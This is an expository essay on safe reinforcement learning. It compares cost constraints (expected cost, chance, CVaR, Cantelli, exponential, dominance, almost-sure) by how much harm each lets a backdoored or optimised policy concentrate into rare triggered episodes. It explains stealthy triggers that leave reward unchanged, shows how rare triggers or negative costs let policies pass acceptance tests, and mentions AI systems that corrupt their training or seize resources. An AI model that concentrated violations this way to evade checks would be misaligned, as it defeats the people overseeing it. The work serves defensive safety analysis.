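# Whether expected-cost safety constraints let adversaries concentrate violations into rare triggered episodes

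## Safety constraints, triggers and three kinds of adversary

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which scores unsafe behaviour, and seeks the highest reward that keeps the cost within a limit. Most methods limit the average cost, so a system can stay within the limit while behaving very badly on rare occasions, if it behaves well the rest of the time. If the bad behaviour occurs under a recognisable condition, anyone who can create that condition can cause the behaviour. Researchers have proposed several other limits, which differ in how much of this they rule out.

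### A robot and a language model

Suppose a simulated robot must drive to a goal without entering the hazard zones on the floor. At every step it observes its surroundings (the state) and moves (the action). Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run is an episode. Reward measures progress on the task, and cost measures violations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study navigation tasks like this one, where a violation adds one to that step's cost. The episode cost, C, is the sum over all steps, and the budget, d, is the limit on C. Their episodes run for up to 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, so a robot that spends 20 steps inside a hazard is still within budget.

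A language model answering prompts fits the same description, but its episodes are much shorter, each consisting of one prompt and one response. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Text has no hazard zones to count, so developers use human judgements to train a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this arrangement. Its costs are positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, whereas the definitions that follow take cost to be zero or more.

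### Five constraints on one distribution

The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a budget. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write the constraint in the general form f(π) ≤ 0, where π is the policy. Setting f(π) = E[C] − d gives the usual limit on average cost, and other choices of f give other limits.

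The cost C varies between episodes even when the policy is fixed, because the robot meets a new floor layout each time and the language model gets a new prompt. C is therefore a random variable, and each constraint below is a condition on its distribution.

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average cost over episodes is at most the budget. |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of episodes exceed the budget. |
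| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst fraction α of episodes cost at most d on average. |
| Stochastic dominance | P(C > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x) for every x | No cost level is exceeded more often than under a reference distribution. |
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Episodes exceed the budget with probability zero. |

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value at risk (VaR). VaR is a quantile of the cost, the lowest level that at most a share δ of episodes exceed. It does not depend on how far those episodes exceed that level.

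Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which finance also calls expected shortfall, averages over those remaining episodes. If F⁻¹(u) is the quantile function, the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, then

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

The symbol α is the size of the tail, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10% of episodes. Some papers, including *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), use the confidence level instead and would write 0.9 for the same tail. An average over the tail cannot be lower than the point where the tail begins, so a CVaR limit with α = δ guarantees the chance constraint at the same budget. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) uses CVaR this way, as a conservative replacement for chance constraints that are too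 hard to compute with directly.

Stochastic dominance requires a reference, and in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the language model before reinforcement learning. Their training method enforces dominance only approximately. It adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model has a lower cost than the old one and requires the total to be large enough. They acknowledge that a large total does not guarantee dominance.

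The almost-sure constraint is the strictest on the list for a given budget, but "with probability one" always refers to a stated distribution of episodes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that this distribution never produces. A still stricter version also limits the cost of each step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a robot arm. A single excessive torque can damage its motors, so a limit on the total cost is of little use.

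In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, one policy meets some of the five constraints and violates others. Out of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each, and the budget is 25. The mean is 10, so the policy meets the expected-cost constraint. One episode in ten is over budget, which satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 but violates one with δ = 0.05. CVaR for the worst 10% is 100, four times the budget, so the policy violates the CVaR constraint, and it violates the almost-sure constraint as well. Whether it meets the dominance constraint depends on the reference. It passes against a reference that costs 100 in a fifth of its episodes and nothing otherwise, but fails against one that never costs more than 50. Chittepu and colleagues describe the mean and CVaR as weighted averages of the same quantiles, with equal weights for the mean and all the weight on the upper quantiles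 for CVaR.

### Where the formulations came from

These constraints all began outside machine learning. Chance constraints go back to Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), who scheduled heating oil production under uncertain weather and demand in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, made the approach a general method for planning over time. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a chance constraint as a compromise for cases where meeting the limit in every possible circumstance would cost too much or be impossible. CMDPs take their standard form from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which deals with controllers that must balance aims such as short delays and high throughput. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the idea to a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook. CVaR optimisation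 comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose an investment portfolio that minimises CVaR and compute its VaR at the same time, and noted that the method could be used outside finance. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, also worked with portfolios. The almost-sure limit on total cost is the most recent of the five in reinforcement learning, where Wachi and colleagues credit it to work by Sootla and others in 2022.

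An adversary can choose its actions in response to the constraint a planner has adopted, unlike weather, demand or share prices, which are hard to predict but do not depend on the constraint. The guarantees therefore need to be re-examined when an adversary is present.

### Triggers

A trigger is a condition in the input or the environment that switches a policy from safe to unsafe behaviour. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against safe reinforcement learning, lists as examples a coloured patch in an image, a red sports car in a video and a fixed sequence in a text. For the robot, a trigger might be a sticker in the camera's view. Conditional misbehaviour is unsafe behaviour that occurs only when a trigger is present, whether somebody implanted it, training produced it by accident, or the policy learned it because it increased reward.

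Guo and colleagues define the ideal triggered policy as one that follows the best policy within the cost limit in normal states and the best policy ignoring the limit in states containing the trigger. The trigger, such as a sticker on the wall, does not alter where the robot ends up after a given movement. They call the triggered policy effective if cost in episodes with the trigger exceeds both the limit and the cost in episodes without it. They call it stealthy if cost stays within the limit when the trigger is absent and reward is no lower when it is present. An operator who watches only the reward will therefore notice no drop when the robot starts driving through hazards.

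Two quantities describe the damage. The trigger frequency, p, is the share of episodes that contain the trigger, and the triggered cost, M, is the cost of each such episode. M depends mainly on what the policy does once the trigger appears. The value of p depends on where the episodes come from, so it can differ between training, testing and use after release.

### Three adversaries

The training attacker tampers with the policy during training and presents the trigger later. In the scenario Guo and colleagues consider, a user pays an outside party to train a policy, or downloads a trained one, and then deploys it directly or after further training. The attacker activates the implanted behaviour by changing the policy's input or its environment. This adversary influences both M, through the implant, and p, by deciding when the trigger appears. If the user tests the policy only on ordinary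 episodes, p can be zero in the test.

The input attacker can choose the policy's inputs once it is in use, but has no access to training. This could mean distorting the robot's sensor readings or, for the language model, writing prompts. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such attacks pushed the costs of safe reinforcement learning policies far above their limits. The attacker in these cases searches for weak spots that training happened to leave, without a planted trigger. M can therefore be no larger than the worst the attacker finds, while p can be as high as the attacker's access allows.

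The third adversary is the optimised policy itself, with no outsider involved. If the shortest way to the goal runs through a hazard, violations earn reward, and a training process that maximises reward under a limit will favour policies that commit violations up to that limit. Calling the policy an "adversary" means only that optimisation favours the violations the constraint is meant to limit, not that the policy has malice or understanding.

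Many algorithms apply the constraint through the Lagrangian method, which maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

where R is the total reward of an episode and λ is a multiplier that acts as the price of cost. While the average cost is above budget the algorithm raises λ, and once it is below budget λ can fall. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, the adjustment depends only on the gap between the average and the budget. Two policies with the same average produce the same adjustment, even if one spreads its cost thinly over all episodes and the other piles it into a few. The method therefore contains no pressure against concentration, which is weaker than saying that it produces concentration. Kushwaha and colleagues note a related result from Altman's theory, that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random between actions so as to land exactly on its limits. Using the whole budget can thus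 be part of the optimum, though the average alone does not determine which episodes the cost falls in.

### Training objective and acceptance test

A constraint can serve as a training objective, which steers the policy during training, or as an acceptance test, which decides whether to release the finished policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its method splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a language model for helpfulness on the first set, while requiring the average measured cost, plus a margin that grows with the spread of the costs, to stay within a limit. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the finished model's average cost using the second, held-out set. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found",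 and the developers may fall back on the model they started with.

Training is pessimistic because a developer who repeatedly checks candidates against the same data will eventually find one that looks safe by luck. The margin offsets some of that overconfidence. Both steps still concern expected cost. The procedure's tolerance, δ, limits the probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high. Unlike the δ of a chance constraint, it does not limit the share of responses that are harmful.

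A policy can be trained under one constraint and tested against another. Tetteh and Fleming take policies from algorithms that limit expected cost, run each for 100 fresh episodes, and call a policy tail-safe if its ten costliest episodes average no more than the budget. *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on a tail-aware training algorithm, tests each policy on 20 episodes, measuring average cost, the share within budget and CVaR for the worst 5%. The worst 5% of 20 episodes is a single episode, so even a test that looks reasonably large gives few observations of the tail.

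The distinction matters most when the threat is the training attacker. A training objective constrains a policy only if the trainer uses it, and a user who downloads a policy cannot tell what its maker optimised. The user can still run an acceptance test, but the result applies only to the kinds of episode tested. The test's value against the input attacker also depends largely on whether it includes the inputs that the attacker will later choose. When the adversary is the optimised policy itself, the developer controls both training and testing, and can train against one summary of the costs and test another. The test stops being an independent check if the developer keeps retraining until a policy passes.

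## How much concentrated harm each constraint permits

The harm a constraint permits is easiest to calculate when an episode has only two possible costs. Suppose the navigating robot drives safely unless a certain sticker is in view of its camera. The sticker appears in a fraction p of episodes, each with cost M, and all other episodes have zero cost. The budget d is again 25. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so M can be at most 1,000, which the robot reaches by spending an entire episode inside a hazard zone. Let p be 0.001.

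The calculations below find the largest M that passes each constraint. They assume that the cost distribution is known exactly and that the trigger occurs somewhere in the episodes the constraint covers. Some answers are above 1,000, and in those cases only the length of the episode limits the harm the triggered robot can do.

### What a limit on the average rules out

The average cost is pM, so the expected-cost constraint requires pM ≤ d, which gives

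M ≤ d/p = 25/0.001 = 25,000.

This is 25 times the highest cost the robot can incur in one episode. A robot that violates at every step of every triggered episode has an average cost of 1 and leaves 96% of its budget unused. The average would reach 25 only if the robot did this in one episode out of 40. *BCPPO* contains the same calculation for a more frequent failure. A policy that has zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest satisfies the constraint whenever 0.05L is within the limit, so with a budget of 25, L can be as high as 500.

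Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, write that a CMDP keeps the average cost below a threshold but provides no guarantee on the tail. That is slightly too strong when costs cannot be negative. Markov's inequality states that, for any positive x,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C]/x.

To prove it, we replace the cost of every episode that reaches x with x, and every other cost with zero. This raises no episode's cost, and the new average is x · P(C ≥ x), so this product is at most E[C]. With an average of 25, at most half of episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. At x = 25 the bound is 1, so the constraint does not limit how many episodes reach the budget.

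The average alone supports no better bound. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) treats the question as a mechanical problem, in which one unit of probability mass must balance at a mean of m with as much of it as possible at or above a level a. Mass beyond a raises the mean more than necessary, so it should sit exactly at a, and the remaining mass should sit at zero for the same reason. The largest share p then satisfies ap = m. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) writes out the resulting two-valued distribution, which is the same as in the two-cost example of the robot with the sticker. For a given average, no other distribution makes episodes of cost M or more as frequent.

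### Chance constraints and CVaR

If M is above 25, every triggered episode is over budget, and the share of episodes over budget is p. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 allows a tenth of episodes to go over budget, so a trigger in one episode out of a thousand satisfies the constraint at any M. The same holds for every δ down to 0.001. Once p exceeds δ, the largest permitted M drops to 25.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe how to rewrite the chance constraint as an expected-cost constraint. Each episode scores one if its cost exceeds the budget and zero otherwise, and the expected score must be at most δ. So an episode that costs 26 scores the same as one that costs 1,000. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful for well-defined failures, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

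CVaR does depend on how costly the violations are, but it averages them with whatever else is in the tail. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 contain the trigger. The worst 10% is 10,000 episodes, so it consists of those 100 and another 9,900 that cost nothing. With M at 1,000 the average over this tail is 10, comfortably within budget. In general, when p is at most α,

CVaR_α(C) = pM/α, so M ≤ αd/p.

At α = 0.1, the CVaR constraint permits an M of 2,500, so a policy that violates at every step of a triggered episode still passes. Rejecting M = 1,000 requires 0.001 × 1,000/α > 25, so α must be below 0.04. When p is at least α, triggered episodes fill the whole tail and CVaR equals M, so M can be at most 25.

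Choosing a smaller α moves the problem to rarer triggers. A limit on the worst 1% holds M to 250 at p = 0.001 but still allows the full 1,000 if the trigger occurs in at most one episode in 4,000. An attacker who knows α can pick a trigger rare enough.

The less cost the robot incurs in ordinary episodes, the more it can incur in triggered ones without breaking either constraint. If ordinary episodes cost 20 each instead of zero, the other 9,900 episodes in the worst 10% use up most of the limit, and M can be at most 520. The expected-cost constraint allows M to reach 5,020, so it still permits the full violation.

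The result also depends on how CVaR is defined. Zhang and colleagues' introduction uses a common shorthand, the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR. This agrees with the integral definition for continuous distributions, but the robot's costs have only two values. With α = 0.1 its VaR is zero, and every episode costs at least zero, so the shorthand gives the plain average of 1, while the integral gives 10. An acceptance test that used the shorthand would therefore check only this robot's average cost.

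The average over a tail is at least the VaR at which the tail begins, so CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d guarantees the chance constraint. The converse fails, since a chance constraint with δ = 0.01 allows the robot any M, while a CVaR limit on the worst 1% allows at most 250. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes the CVaR limit as the tightest convex constraint that guarantees the chance constraint. Convexity makes optimisation manageable. The guarantee holds for the true CVaR, but according to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), it may not hold for an estimate from a sample.

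### Replacing a CVaR limit with a tighter average

For non-negative costs, a sufficiently low average limit guarantees a CVaR limit. Tangri and Calliess give Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula in terms of the size of the tail:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α }.

CVaR_α(C) is a minimum over ν, so it is no larger than the expression's value at ν = 0. That value is E[C]/α, because C is never negative. So if E[C] ≤ αd, then CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

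Lowering the robot's average limit from 25 to 2.5 thus guarantees that its worst 10% of episodes average no more than 25. It also permits the same M as limiting that tail average to 25 directly, since 2.5/0.001 is 2,500. When the trigger is rarer than α, all the cost falls in the tail, so the tail average is the overall average divided by α.

Compared with the average limit of 2.5, the CVaR limit of 25 has the advantage of leaving room for small, evenly spread costs, which may be unavoidable if the robot is to reach its goal. A robot that clips a hazard for ten steps in every episode has an average cost of 10 and a CVaR of 10, so it meets the CVaR limit but fails the average limit. However, every policy that meets the average limit also meets the CVaR limit, so the CVaR limit can never give more protection against a trigger than the average limit does.

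### Almost-sure and dominance constraints

The almost-sure constraint requires M ≤ 25 for every p above zero. The limit is the same whether the trigger appears in one episode in a billion or in half of them. If p is zero under the stated distribution, the constraint does not limit M.

A dominance constraint requires a reference policy to exceed every cost level at least as often as the robot does. If the robot incurs a cost of M in triggered episodes, which make up a share p of the total, and nothing otherwise, it passes if and only if the reference incurs M or more in at least a share p of its own episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's illustrative policy incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing otherwise. With that policy as the reference, the robot can incur at most 100 in triggered episodes, for any p up to 0.1. If the reference's costs instead follow an exponential distribution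 with mean 25, which has a thinner but longer tail, M can reach 173 at p = 0.001 and 288 at p = 0.00001.

The protection is therefore only as good as the reference. Any policy passes when compared with itself, so using a downloaded model as its own reference gives no protection against a trigger already implanted in it. The comparison also ignores which episodes incur the cost. A model with a cost of 100 on a tenth of prompts chosen by an attacker would pass against a reference with the same cost on a random tenth.

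Chittepu and colleagues train with an approximate version that counts only the quantiles where the new policy costs less than the reference, and this version is much weaker against triggers than exact dominance. Suppose the reference costs 50 in every episode, while the new policy costs nothing in 99.9% of episodes and M in the rest. The gaps at the counted quantiles add up to 0.999 × 50 = 49.95 however large M is, well above the minimum of 10 that they require in their experiments. Their proof that the tail improves needs the gaps at the other quantiles, where the new policy costs more, to vanish. They report that those gaps typically approach zero as training converges, but a total near zero is compatible with a very large M. With M at 1,000, those gaps add up to only 0.001 × 950 = 0.95.

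### Penalties that rise faster with concentration

Both the average and CVaR permit an M that grows in proportion to 1/p. Other constraints penalise concentration more steeply.

Cantelli's inequality bounds the upper tail using the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For any positive λ,

P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

It follows from Markov's inequality. Take any u of zero or more. If C − μ is at least λ, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The expected value of that square is σ² + u², so the probability is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)², and u = σ²/λ makes this bound as small as possible. Tangri and Calliess turn the inequality into a constraint by setting λ = d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most δ. Rearranged, with the mean no higher than d, the condition is

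μ + √((1 − δ)/δ) · σ ≤ d.

At δ = 0.1 the multiplier on σ is 3. A robot with M = 1,000 has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 31.6, so the left side is about 96 and the robot fails. For the two-cost robot in general, σ = M√(p(1 − p)), and

M ≤ d/(p + 3√(p(1 − p))) ≈ 261.

For small p, the permitted M grows roughly as 1/√p. Tangri and Calliess explain that the constraint is equivalent to limiting the worst-case CVaR over all distributions with the same mean and variance. Any policy that satisfies it therefore also meets the CVaR and chance constraints at the same δ.

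The Cantelli limit can penalize improvement, because the standard deviation counts variation below the mean as well as above it. A robot with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has no variance and passes. If its cost drops to zero in half of its episodes, its mean and standard deviation both become 12.5, the left side rises to 50, and it fails. The improved robot still meets the almost-sure constraint, so meeting that constraint does not guarantee meeting the Cantelli limit.

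An exponential penalty reacts more sharply still. Chow and colleagues trace it to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972 and call it one of the earliest risk measures for sequential decisions. As a constraint it reads

E[exp(βC)] ≤ exp(βd),

where β sets how fast the penalty grows. With β = 1/25, every additional 25 units of cost multiply an episode's weight by about 2.7. The robot's two costs give 1 − p + p · exp(βM) on the left side, and solving for M gives

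M ≤ (1/β) ln(1 + (exp(βd) − 1)/p) ≈ 186.

Making the trigger ten times rarer raises this limit by only about 58, because M grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Chow and colleagues caution that β is often hard to choose, and the robot's limit depends heavily on it. The limit on M is 32 at β = 1, close to the almost-sure limit, but 3,270 at β = 0.001, which is high enough to allow the full violation again.

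This constraint strictly limits extreme episodes but is lenient near the budget. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(βC) gives Chernoff's inequality, P(C ≥ x) ≤ exp(−β(x − d)). This bound is tiny at x = 1,000 but equals 1 at x = d. A policy that cost 26 in 93% of its episodes and nothing in the others would pass. Satisfying the exponential constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy satisfies either the chance constraint or the CVaR constraint at the same budget.

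Entropic value at risk closes this gap. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that it comes from setting the Chernoff bound equal to α and solving for the cost level, which here gives (1/z) ln(E[exp(zC)]/α), minimized over positive z. It is never lower than CVaR, which is never lower than VaR, and according to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) it approaches the worst possible cost as α shrinks to zero. Limiting it to 25 at α = 0.1 keeps the robot's M to about 58.

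### The limits side by side

The last column of this table gives the highest trigger frequency at which a violation at every step of a triggered episode still satisfies the constraint. The dominance row uses the reference that has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes.

| Constraint (d = 25) | Largest permitted M | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Highest p at which M = 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
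| Expected cost | d/p | 25,000 | 2,500,000 | 0.025 |
| Chance, δ = 0.1 | no limit if p ≤ δ, otherwise d | no limit | no limit | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | αd/p if p ≤ α, otherwise d | 2,500 | 250,000 | 0.0025 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | αd/p if p ≤ α, otherwise d | 250 | 25,000 | 0.00025 |
| Cantelli, δ = 0.1 | d/(p + 3√(p(1 − p))) | 261 | 2,632 | 0.00007 |
| Exponential, β = 1/25 | (1/β) ln(1 + (exp(βd) − 1)/p) | 186 | 301 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
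| Entropic VaR, α = 0.1 | found numerically | 58 | 101 | about 10⁻⁴² |
| Dominance | 100 if p ≤ 0.1, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Almost-sure | d if p > 0 | 25 | 25 | none |

The Cantelli constraint rejects the full violation at p = 0.001. At p = 0.00001, both Cantelli and CVaR for the worst 1% accept it. A smaller δ or α would make them reject it, but choosing the value requires anticipating how rare the trigger will be. The exponential and entropic constraints would accept the full violation only if the trigger were too rare to matter in practice. Their disadvantage is that whether a policy is accepted depends heavily on its few highest-cost episodes.

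### When harmless behaviour earns credit

These limits change if costs are signed, as in *Safe RLHF*, where a harmless response has a negative cost. Suppose each ordinary episode costs −g instead of zero. With p = 0.001, each unit of g raises the permitted M by 999 under the expected-cost constraint, by 99 under CVaR for the worst 10%, and by about 9 under the Cantelli constraint. The CVaR limit rises because ordinary episodes still make up most of the worst 10%. A low average also no longer guarantees a low CVaR. A policy that costs −25 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has an average of −12.5 and a CVaR of 100.

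*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) analyses the financial version of this problem. The trader has limited liability, so losses beyond some point fall on somebody else. Suppose the market offers a portfolio that costs nothing, might make money, and has an expected shortfall of zero or less because gains within the tail offset the losses. The trader can buy a million times as much and still satisfy the limit, while the potential loss grows a millionfold. Armstrong and Brigo tested options on the S&P 500 share index and found that such portfolios exist even for very small tails under some realistic models of prices.

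They recommend limiting expected utility instead, with a utility function that falls more than proportionally as losses grow. One of their examples raises losses to a power greater than one and ignores gains. With a power of two, the robot's constraint becomes E[max(C, 0)²] ≤ d², which limits M to 791 whatever the value of g. The exponential constraint is similarly robust. Credit in ordinary episodes can at most remove those episodes' contribution to the expectation, which raises the limit on M from 186 to 198.

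The analogy with trading is imperfect because a language model cannot multiply its costs at will; the cost model's scores have a limited range in practice. Even so, a modest g of 10 raises the M that CVaR for the worst 10% permits from 2,500 to 3,490. Setting negative costs to zero before applying the constraint would remove this effect.

### A million episodes

Over a million episodes, a trigger with p = 0.001 appears about 1,000 times. If the robot commits a violation at every step of those episodes (M = 1,000), the total cost is about a million, while the expected-cost constraint allows 25 million. Under the almost-sure constraint, the same episodes could add at most 25,000. At p = 0.00001, the trigger appears about ten times, for a total cost of about 10,000, or at most 250 under the almost-sure constraint. The rarer trigger does less total damage, even though most of the constraints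 permit a higher M for it.

The almost-sure constraint limits total cost no more strictly than the expected-cost constraint. It permits a robot to incur a cost of 25 in every episode, which adds up to 25 million over a million episodes, the same maximum as under the expected-cost constraint. The CVaR, Cantelli, exponential and entropic constraints have the same ceiling, since each of them also keeps the average cost at or below d. The chance constraint permits a higher total. With δ = 0.1, a robot can incur a cost of 25 in 90% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 10%, for a total of 122.5 million over a million episodes.

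These totals assume that the trigger stays as rare as it was when the constraint was applied. An attacker who can place the sticker controls p. Once the trigger appears in more than one episode out of 40, the average rises above 25. If it appears in every episode, a robot that passed the expected-cost constraint with M = 1,000 accumulates a total of one billion, 40 times what the constraint was meant to allow. The total would be 261 million if the Cantelli constraint had limited M to 261, and 186 million under the exponential constraint. Under the almost-sure constraint it would still be 25 million, provided that the trigger had some chance of appearing in the original distribution.

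## The case for constraining expected cost

A limit on the average cost per episode also limits the expected total cost, however unevenly that cost is spread across episodes. If cost is proportional to real harm, the constraint therefore caps total expected harm, with rare disasters counted in full. Suppose the robot injures somebody in one episode out of 1,000, and its developers assign an injury a cost of 1,000,000. The average cost is then at least 1,000, which is 40 times the budget. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 could still accept this robot. On this view, the bound M ≤ d/p is a fair trade-off between severity and frequency because it requires a harm ten times as large to be ten times as rare.

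### Many small harms

Ray, Achiam and Amodei rely on a similar proportionality in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. They judge the safety of a training run by its average cost per step, reasoning that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost is clearly worse than a steady run with the same average.

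When harms are small and numerous, the average also predicts the total well. A cost that lies between 0 and 1,000 and averages 25 has a standard deviation of at most 156, which it reaches when one episode in 40 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. If episodes are independent, the total over a million of them has a standard deviation of at most 156,000, or 0.6% of the expected 25 million. For the same average cost, an operator who only pays for repairs would therefore pay about the same total whether the robot scratched the furniture a little in every episode or wrecked it in a few.

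Independence fails if an attacker starts putting the sticker in front of the robot every day. Even then, averages may be enough if the operator can respond in time. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then need to care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

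In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the largest difference a single decision can make to the outcome, and k is the number of decisions before training catches up with new data. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to grow no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If we treat each of the robot's episodes as one decision, with a worst cost of 1,000 and retraining after 100 episodes, ρk is 100,000, or 0.4% of the 25 million the budget allows over a million episodes.

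The argument fails when ρk is large compared with everything at stake. A robot that can kill someone may do so before the first retraining, and no later improvement in the average makes up for it. Christiano's definition also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, since retraining could not correct them. *Low stakes alignment* treats such catastrophes as a separate problem that is harder to define.

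Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps, and AI systems still do great damage because nobody understands the steps. The √T bound is also proved only for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds. An operator must also keep measuring cost after release, because retraining cannot correct violations missing from the data.

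### Why averages are easy to compute with

Expected cost has a second advantage, which is that it adds up over time. Let c(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s, and let V(s) be the expected cost of the rest of the episode starting from s. Under a policy π,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)],

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool of reinforcement learning. It breaks a long episode into one step and a remainder of the same form. It works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the costs already incurred don't affect the expected cost still to come. Under a chance constraint they matter: a robot that has already incurred a cost of 20 has only 5 left before it exceeds the budget, while a robot in the same place with a clean record has 25. A planner would have to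 add the running cost to the state.

For a small problem with known probabilities, the best policy under an expected-cost constraint is the solution of a linear program. Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions and that every episode eventually ends. Instead of choosing the policy directly, we choose x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that the robot takes action a in state s. With r(s, a) for the reward and μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the problem is to maximise

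Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, so that the average cost is within budget;
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ P(s′|s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′, so that the robot enters each state as often as it acts there;
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Every expression is linear in x, so standard software finds the best solution. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the best policy chooses action a in that state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of these visitation frequencies that gives later steps less weight.

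The frequencies are enough to calculate the average cost, but they do not show how visits are grouped into episodes. The tail of the cost distribution depends on that grouping, and the linear program is simple partly because it omits this information.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method reaches the same solution by subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, or a detour with a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget is 25, so the best policy takes the shortcut half of the time and earns an average reward of 8. Let λ be the penalty per unit of cost. After the penalty, the shortcut's reward is 10 − 50λ and the detour's is still 6, so the shortcut is better when λ is below 0.08 and the detour is better when λ is above it.

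For any λ, no permitted policy can earn more reward than the value of the better route plus 25λ, which is λ times the whole budget. At λ = 0.08 this limit is 6 + 2 = 8, exactly what the best permitted policy earns, so there is no duality gap. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the linear programs for this kind of problem have no duality gap. The developer can therefore search for the right λ and train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

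After each update of the policy, the algorithm changes the price to

max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.001 and a starting price of zero, λ rises by 0.025 at a time until it reaches 0.1. The robot switches to the detour, λ falls to 0.075, the robot switches back, and the cycle repeats. The cost averages 25 over the cycle, but each individual policy costs either 50 or nothing. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but Achiam and colleagues make the same point about them: only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, add that averaging the policies from different stages of training is not an option for a large language model.

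A developer could avoid these cycles by fixing λ in advance, but the right value is hard to guess. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a circle larger than the safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, its costs were enormous, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A budget is easier to choose because the developer can state it in units of cost before training starts.

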